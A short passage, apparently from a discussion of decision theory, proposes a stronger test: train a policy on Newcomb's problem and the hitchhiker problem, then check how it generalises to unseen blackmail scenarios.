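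So the reply answers a doubt about the policy's value in training, but the objection is still a sound warning about new problems. A stronger test would train a policy on Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker, with varying stakes and accuracies, and then test it on both kinds of blackmail, which it would not have seen before. If the policy refused to pay in both, but switched to paying in mechanical blackmail once the blackmailer became unreliable enough, its behavior would be hard to explain as a habit of one-boxing or of giving money away.
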